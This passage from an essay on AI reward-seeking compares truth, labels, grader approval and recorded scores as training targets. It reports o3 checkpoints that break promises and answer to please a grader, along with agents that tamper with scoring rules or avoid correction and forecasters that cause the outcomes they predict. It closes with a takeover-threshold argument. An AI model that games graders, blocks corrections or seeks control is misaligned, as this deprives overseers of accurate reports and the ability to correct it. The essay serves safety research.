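| Early checkpoint broke its promise | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late checkpoint broke its promise | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made keeping promises more salient. The late checkpoint still broke promises at close to its original rate when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, since it was already doing what they said would earn reward. A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

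A late checkpoint's reasoning sometimes made its choice explicit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes a case in which a user asked one such checkpoint for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

#### How far the result reaches

None of these experiments included the truth among the competing targets. A choice of quotation marks has no correct answer, and a promise concerns what the model does rather than what is true. The o3 results show that reinforcement learning made one model more likely to follow its grader over users and developers, but they don't show how it would choose between a true answer and a false one that the grader preferred.

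The method also does not distinguish the grader's approval from the recorded score. To do that, researchers could write documents in which the grader approves of loops but a software fault records full marks for list comprehensions. The method rates a model as equally reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or to avoid retraining, because in both cases the model responds to beliefs about the grader.

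The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents during more complicated work, and an untested authority might have influenced them more than the grader did. Future models might also notice implanted beliefs.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported that the effect didn't appear when the method was applied to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning against automatic checkers. Olmo's training may not have made it follow its grader, or the documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get their own documents to work, and they warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. For now, the trend in o3 is good evidence about that model but weaker evidence about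 reinforcement learning in general.

### Why varied training might favour seeking reward

One possible reason for a difference between models is the variety of their training. *Physics of RL* represents this in a mathematical model that divides a system's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about reward and those where it doesn't. Its expected reward on the task is

p × g + (1 − p) × l,

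where p is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, g is the average reward of those attempts and l is the average reward of the rest. The essay calls l the local skill, because it comes from habits that suit that particular task. Usually p starts out very small.

On a single task, reasoning about reward can win out over the local habits in two ways. It may earn more from the start, with g staying above l long enough for p to grow, or it may start level and improve faster. If the local habits improve quickly enough to catch up, training stops increasing p.

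Extra tasks matter because learning on one can carry over to another. Suppose a developer trains on 200 tasks at once, and 5% of each task's effect on reward-seeking carries over to each of the others. Reward-seeking on any one task then grows about eleven times as fast as it would from that task alone (1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95). Local habits get no such help if they don't carry over. In the essay's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more tasks it took for it to win out. The relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

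*Physics of RL* relies on several assumptions, and its author calls some of them unrealistic:

- Reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average.
- It carries over between tasks at least as well as local skill does.
- With enough practice, both approaches can reach a perfect score.
- Getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other.
- Every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, with nothing in between.

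The assumption that the two approaches don't help each other is especially doubtful for a question-answering model. Predicting what a competent grader will accept about peanuts usually takes medical knowledge, so a reward-seeker needs the same knowledge as a model that just answers. A commenter on the essay concludes that reward-seeking that depends on local skill shouldn't be learned, because it adds a burden without any benefit. The author takes nearly the opposite view, that if the reward-seeker can use all the knowledge in the local habits, it starts from a stronger position and should win more easily.

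Which of them is right depends on how often the grader is predictably wrong. In the 10,000-question example, a model that uses its medical knowledge and also predicts what the grader will accept scores three percentage points higher than one that only tries to be right. If the penalty for this extra step, such as a developer's penalty on longer reasoning, is smaller than that gain, varied training should spread the habit. If the grader is never predictably wrong, the step adds nothing to the score, and even a small penalty would count against it.

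*Physics of RL* recommends testing these ideas on small language models, where researchers can control the advantage of reward-seeking and measure how far it generalises. Its author thinks that analysing existing training runs would be hopelessly difficult because researchers could not study each assumption separately.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team checked it experimentally on more than one reinforcement learning pipeline. They want to use it to compare and test arguments about why traits spread, most of which have so far been qualitative.

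## What each target gives the model reason to do

A model can answer the peanut question better by knowing more medicine, but nothing it writes will change how infants react to peanuts. A forecast, however, can affect the event it predicts, because that event hasn't happened yet. Suppose that in January an investor asks a model whether a firm will default on its debts by the end of March. Lenders may read the answer and act on it, and their decisions may determine whether the firm defaults. The truth then depends partly on the answer, so even a model that aims at the truth may have a reason to influence the world.

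| Target | What counts as success | What could bring it about besides a better answer | Whose conduct matters | When the incentive ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the firm does what the answer said | changing what happens to the firm | lenders, customers and managers | when the firm defaults or March ends |
| Label | the answer matches the label | nothing, if the label already exists; otherwise, influencing the event or the labeller | whoever writes the label, and anyone who affects the firm | when the label is final |
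| Grader's verdict | the grader approves | changing what the grader believes or notices | the grader | when the verdict is final |
| Recorded score | the stored number is high | changing the number, or stopping others from correcting it | whoever runs and checks the software | when nobody can change the number any more |

A model will act on these reasons only if it plans ahead, realises it could have the effect and has a way to produce it.

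### Making a forecast come true

Suppose the firm has a 30% chance of defaulting if nobody reads a forecast. If the model says "no", lenders relax and the chance falls to 20%. If it says "yes", they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90%. "No" is then right 80% of the time and "yes" 90%. A model that aims to be right about what happens should therefore say "yes", although this triples the firm's risk compared with giving no forecast. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a respected question-answering system predicts a bankruptcy, investors lose confidence, and the firm goes bankrupt.

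The model could also become more accurate by learning more. Suppose studying the firm's accounts would let it forecast correctly 85% of the time if nobody read its answers. That is more than the 70% it would get by answering "no" without studying them, but less than the 90% it would get by causing a panic. A goal of truth gives the model reason to choose research over influence only when research would make its answers more accurate than influence would.

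Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of reason using a system that recommends how much a person should eat, based on a step counter. Better software in the counter would help the system by giving it better information. More exercise would help by directly improving the person's fitness, which the system is trying to raise. For the forecaster, clearer accounts would provide information, while a new loan to the firm would change the outcome.

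*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks usually want the opposite of a self-fulfilling forecast, a warning that prevents what it predicts. If "yes" prompted the firm's managers to raise money in time, the warning would have been useful even though the answer turned out to be false. A model that aims to be right about what happens has a reason to withhold such warnings.

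When a model makes a forecast, aiming at the truth could mean at least three things. The model could try to predict what will happen after people read its answer, predict what would have happened if nobody had read it, or report what the evidence supports. Only the first goal gives it a reason to choose an answer for its effect on the firm. Questions about peanuts don't distinguish between these goals, so training on such questions wouldn't settle which one a model learned.

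### Reading incentives from a diagram

Everitt and several groups of co-authors use causal influence diagrams to work out what a system could gain by influencing. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond or octagon for the score it is trying to raise, and a circle for anything else. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the system knows when it decides. The main path for the default question is

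answer → what happens to the firm → score.

Another arrow runs directly from the answer to the score, because the score depends on whether the answer matches the outcome. Influencing the firm can raise the score only because a path runs from the answer through the firm to the score. A developer can break that path by keeping the answer from anyone who could affect the firm, or by making the score independent of what happens to the firm.

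If the diagram is accurate, a missing path rules the incentive out, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible, since lenders might ignore the forecast. The broader 2019 definition counted anything the system would benefit from controlling, even if it couldn't control it. Everitt and colleagues gave gravity as an example of something we might like to change but can't. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) says this definition overstates the incentives that shape what an agent does. For example, the forecaster might benefit from controlling the oil price, but that doesn't influence its answer if no answer could move the price.

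The diagrams describe a system that does whatever raises the score they show. A model whose weights no longer change receives no score in use, so Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) call its score "a kind of fiction" in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. They expect the model to act as if it were still trying to raise the score it had in training. That expectation may be wrong, as it was for the CoinRun agent. A diagram can predict what such a model will do only if it shows the model's own goal in place of the training score, so each of the four targets needs its own diagram.

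### Labels written before and after the answer

If a developer trains a model on firms whose outcomes were decided years ago, the model's answers can't affect the labels, so the diagram has no arrow from the answer to the label. Everitt and colleagues say that, once deployed, a system trained this way will still act as if its answers can't affect the label, even if they can.

Suppose instead that the developer keeps training the model on new forecasts and adds each label after the event. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that predicts stock prices, where the label comes after people have traded on the prediction. The answer can then affect the label again, so a model that aims at the label has the same reason to influence the firm as one that aims at the truth. It can also have a reason to influence the labeller. If the firm misses a payment in March and makes it a week later, someone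 has to decide whether to record a default. Unlike a model that aims at the truth, one that aims at the label gains if that decision matches its forecast.

A model might learn to match labels from old files and then get a question that nobody has labeled yet. Its training would never have rewarded it for influencing a label, so it would have had no practice at this. But if its goal covers whatever label is eventually written, it now has a reason to try to influence that label.

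### Persuading the grader

A grader can approve or reject the forecast in January, without waiting to see whether the firm defaults. The model then has no reason to influence lenders, but it may have reason to change the grader's beliefs.

Changing beliefs and giving a better answer can both raise a rating. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, separate two such effects for a system that recommends posts to a user. A post can get clicks because it suits the user's interests, or it can change the user's opinions so that they click more predictably. The designers want only the first effect. To isolate the second, Everitt and colleagues ask how often the user would click on the usual post if a different post had already changed their opinions. The same comparison for a grader is

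gain from persuasion = rating of the answer after the explanation − rating of the same answer before it.

Suppose a grader who thinks the firm is sound would rate "yes" at 0.3, but rates it at 0.8 after reading the model's account of the firm's debts. The account raised her rating by 0.5 by changing what she believes. The increase is the same whether the account was fair or misleading, so a goal of approval gives the model no reason to prefer a fair account unless she could tell the difference.

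Debate is one way to help the user. Two systems argue for rival answers, and the one that convinces her gets the reward. Everitt and colleagues note that the winner isn't guaranteed to be right, but each system has a reason to point out flaws in the other's case. The reward still goes to the more persuasive system, so debate helps only if a false answer is harder to defend against an opponent than a true one.

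The grader could also wait until April and rate the forecast against what happened. A misleading explanation would then help the model much less, but the model would again have a reason to influence the firm.

### Securing the number and preventing corrections

A goal about the recorded score gives a model reason to change the score if it can, and to stop people from changing it back. Suppose a model is asked whether a firm will fail, and gets full marks in January for answering "yes". If the firm survives, someone may correct the score in April. A model that aims at the recorded score gains by preventing the correction, but a model that aims at the truth doesn't, because the correction doesn't change what happened to the firm.

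Everitt and colleagues study both kinds of interference in their paper on reward tampering. In one example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want it to collect diamonds, but the scoring rule initially rewards rocks. The rule corrects itself if the agent passes a square that represents the user, and other squares let the agent change the rule. The agent gets the highest score by changing the rule to reward both objects and then collecting both.

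In symbols, the agent's reward at time t is

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state of the grid and Θₜ is the scoring rule in force at that time. The agent can raise this reward by changing either one. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent judge its plans by the rule in force when it makes them, replacing Θₜ with Θ at the time of planning. A plan to change the rule then gains nothing directly.

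But the agent may still foresee that it will follow a corrected rule later, and avoid the correction so that its future actions serve the present rule. In the grid, such an agent leaves the rule alone but keeps away from the user. For the agent to have no reason to avoid correction either, it has to plan as if it would keep following the present rule. It then neither changes the rule nor avoids the user. This works if the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions, and if each rule scores the state of the world without regard to which rule is in force. However, the agent doesn't prepare for corrections and may end up unable to do what a new rule requires.

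An agent could also aim at what its user intends and treat feedback only as evidence about that. It then has no reason to falsify the feedback, but it has a reason to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues warn that this could lead the agent to press the user for information in unacceptable ways. The agent also needs good assumptions about how feedback relates to the user's intentions, or it may believe corrupted feedback.

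Sometimes the scoring rule is sound but receives false information. In an invented example from the same paper, a self-driving car finds a fault that makes its GPS receiver report that it has arrived, so it stops driving, much like the agent that held a sheet of paper in front of the camera. One remedy is to base the score on what the agent believes about the world, not on what the sensor reports. A car that knows the reading is false still believes that it hasn't arrived, so it gains nothing from the fault. But the scoring program must then be able to interpret the agent's beliefs, a problem much like finding out what the vault's predictor knows about the diamond.

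Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that learn while acting in the same environment that computes their rewards. They expect many of the results to carry over to offline training but haven't worked out the details.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove the reason for self-fulfilling forecasts. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle writes its forecast, and then a random draw decides whether anyone will read it. Usually people do, and the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before they see the answer. Occasionally nobody does, and an automatic checker waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. The reward is

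R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer goes unread and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the forecast, and S is a scoring rule that gives the best average score when o equals the expected outcome. One such rule is −(F − o)².

The model's best forecast is 30%, the firm's chance of defaulting if nobody reads the answer. A forecast of 90% could cause a panic only if people read it, and then the reward is 0 whatever happens. The diagram has no arrow into the reward when people read the answer, and no arrow from the answer to the firm when they don't.

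A forecast may become wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw the prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 when people saw the network predict 6. To be right, the network would have had to predict 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that people didn't see, but not on those they did.

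The design also needs a lot of questions. If 1 answer in 100 goes unread, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. Someone must be able to find out the right answer whenever the oracle's answer goes unread. For a question about a medical treatment, this means testing the treatment even though nobody has seen the oracle's advice. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the world model the system uses for planning. This avoids discarding real answers, but the system's forecasts depend on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads them.

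Other oracles can restore the incentive. An investor who can't see one oracle's answer might ask another. The first oracle would then be forecasting a world where people had read the second one's answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke say that nobody should ask again. The same problem arises if several banks run their own oracles with separate random draws, since an answer that goes unread at one bank may be public at another.

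The design controls only the oracle's reward for the current question, so the oracle must also not care about later ones. A commenter in *problems with counterfactual oracles* thinks this may be hard to ensure. Another, in the discussion *oracle paper*, suggests that a very capable oracle might treat its own answer as evidence of how similar oracles answered in the past. It might then choose an answer because of what that answer would imply about theirs, even if later questions didn't affect its reward.

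### Keeping downstream effects out of training

Bengio and colleagues apply a broader rule to their proposed Scientist AI Predictor. Training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of what its published answers cause or might cause. They call such training consequence-invariant. For instance, developers couldn't publish forecasts from five versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that version's forecasts might have caused the defaults they predicted.

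The Predictor can still take the effects of publishing an answer into account. A consistent forecast q has to satisfy

q = P(default if q is published).

In the invented example, forecasts of 20% and 90% are both consistent. The expected squared error of a consistent forecast q is q(1 − q), which is 0.16 for 20% and 0.09 for 90%, so a system that chose only for accuracy would pick 90%. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, a separate program chooses the forecast using written criteria that people can audit, and it can take safety into account. If no forecast is consistent, the program can pick the one that comes closest.

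What happens to the firm can become an ordinary observation in the data for a later training run. The later version of the Predictor then learns from a world that the earlier version influenced. But the current run uses fixed data and doesn't reward the Predictor for influencing what developers collect next.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Swapping future outcomes that are equally likely under the starting assumptions should leave training the same, except that those outcomes are swapped throughout. A Predictor that exactly matched the Bayesian posterior would also have this symmetry, but a partly trained one generally wouldn't.

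Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves one step left or right at a time, with published forecasts influencing the direction. A symmetrical Predictor that pulled the number towards 5 from one side would have to pull equally towards −5 from the other, so it couldn't steer the number to 5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to 0, because 0 stays in place when left and right are swapped. Bengio and colleagues say that the symmetry is hard to test from behaviour. Exactly how the symmetry relates to the plain-language rule is still an open question.

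Removing rewards for influence doesn't guarantee that training never produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. For a chosen kind of harm, Bengio and colleagues bound the chance by

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training loss, before training makes some more likely than others. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small but haven't measured them. The bound covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but not honest mistakes, misuse or agents that someone builds around the Predictor.

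The rule would help less with an ordinary answerer. Unlike the Predictor, an ordinary answerer starts from a pretrained language model, which may have learned human goals from text before any rule about rewards applies.

| Remedy | Truth | Label written later | Grader's verdict | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train only on labels that already exist | yes | yes | no | no |
| Score only unread answers | yes | yes, if the label reports the event | only if nobody sees the answer before grading it | no |
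| Judge plans by the present scoring rule | no | no | no | changes to the rule only |
| Score the agent's beliefs | no | no | no | false inputs only |
| Never train on downstream effects | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the training software is secure |

In this table, "yes" means that training no longer rewards the kind of influence that the target would otherwise encourage. The model may still learn a goal that favours such influence. For example, a model trained only on old defaults could come to aim at being right about firms in general.

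### Whether some targets are safer

For the peanut question, where the model can't affect the facts, the truth seems to be the safest target and the recorded score the most dangerous. The order is less clear for the firm. A model that wants its forecast to come true has reason to influence lenders and managers until the end of March, while one that wants a grader's approval has no further reason to act once she has given her verdict in January.

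Copies of the model might also cooperate more if they aim at the truth. If two copies have both answered "yes", both become right if the firm defaults. If each copy aims only for a high score of its own, it has little to gain from helping the other. Redwood Research expects a model that seeks reward on the episode, and that the developer has assigned to monitor another copy, to report that copy's misconduct, since hiding it could reduce the model's reward and would not increase it.

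The length of the episode matters for the same reason. A model that gets its reward after one short task has few actions in which to gain control of anything, but a long plan could be worthwhile for a model that treats its whole time in use as one episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that developers could cause this by training a model during real use, if they reward each action for its contribution to the success of the whole deployment.

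A goal that extends beyond the current answer gives the model more to gain from advantages that help with many questions. Suppose better data would raise a forecaster's accuracy by five percentage points. On average, that would add a twentieth of a right answer on one question and 5,000 right answers over 100,000 questions. A model whose goal is to be right as often as possible in future could also benefit from more computing power and from staying in use. It could be more dangerous than a model whose goal is a high score on a single answer.

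Developers can also limit what a model can do. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This leaves little room for persuasion, but "yes" was enough to cause the panic in the default example. They recommend asking such an oracle only questions whose best answer stays the same when people know it. An agent that can trade shares or send messages could influence the firm without publishing a forecast, and hiding its answer would not undo that influence.

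#### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen argues that reward-seekers and similar models often want something that people can easily give them. For example, a developer can record a high score with little effort. Such a model has less reason to seek power than one that wants to reshape the world over the long term. It is also likely to misbehave visibly at first, because it can get what it wants only during the current task. Mallen still expects sufficiently capable models of this kind to be dangerous.

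A model that aims for approval tries hard only where someone might check, so the rest of its work may only look good. An investor can compare a forecast of defaults with what happened in March, but much AI safety research can't be checked this way. Progress in making AI more capable is easier to measure, so reward-seeking models may speed it up more than they help with safety. Mallen considers this the main near-term risk.

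A model that has no reward to seek once deployed may have unstable goals, because it may reflect on what to pursue and adopt a more ambitious goal. If one copy does this, that goal could spread to other copies through shared memory or messages.

If a developer can satisfy the model with few resources, so can anyone else who can credibly promise it a high score. A firm's competitor could make such a promise in exchange for a forecast that damages the firm. Another AI system with more ambitious goals could do the same to recruit the model's help.

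**Taking control to make sure.** A very capable model may find it more reliable to take control than to trust people to keep giving it high scores, even though it wants little. Suppose it gets its high score with probability a if it cooperates. If it tries to take control, it succeeds with probability s and then gets the score for certain, but gets nothing if it fails. A model that cares only about the score will try if

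s > a.

If developers grant the score 99% of the time, so that a is 0.99, the model needs to be more than 99% sure that a takeover would succeed before it has reason to try. If they grant it 60% of the time, the threshold drops to 60%. A model whose goal would be 1% fulfilled under human control and completely fulfilled after a takeover would try at any chance of success above 1%. A modest goal can therefore keep a model cooperative for longer, but not once it is nearly certain to succeed.

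This is one argument for Mallen's suggestion that developers give such models most of what they want as long as the models appear to cooperate. A model would then have less to gain from taking control or accepting someone else's offer. But if it gets a high score whatever it answers, wanting a high score no longer gives it a reason to answer well. Mallen accepts that its work could get worse and hopes other motives would lead it to help. He calls the whole analysis speculative.

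The suggestion suits models whose goal is approval or a high recorded score, because developers control both. A developer could also satisfy a model whose goal is to match a label by showing it the label. But nobody can simply make a model's forecast about the firm come true, and the developer shouldn't want to.
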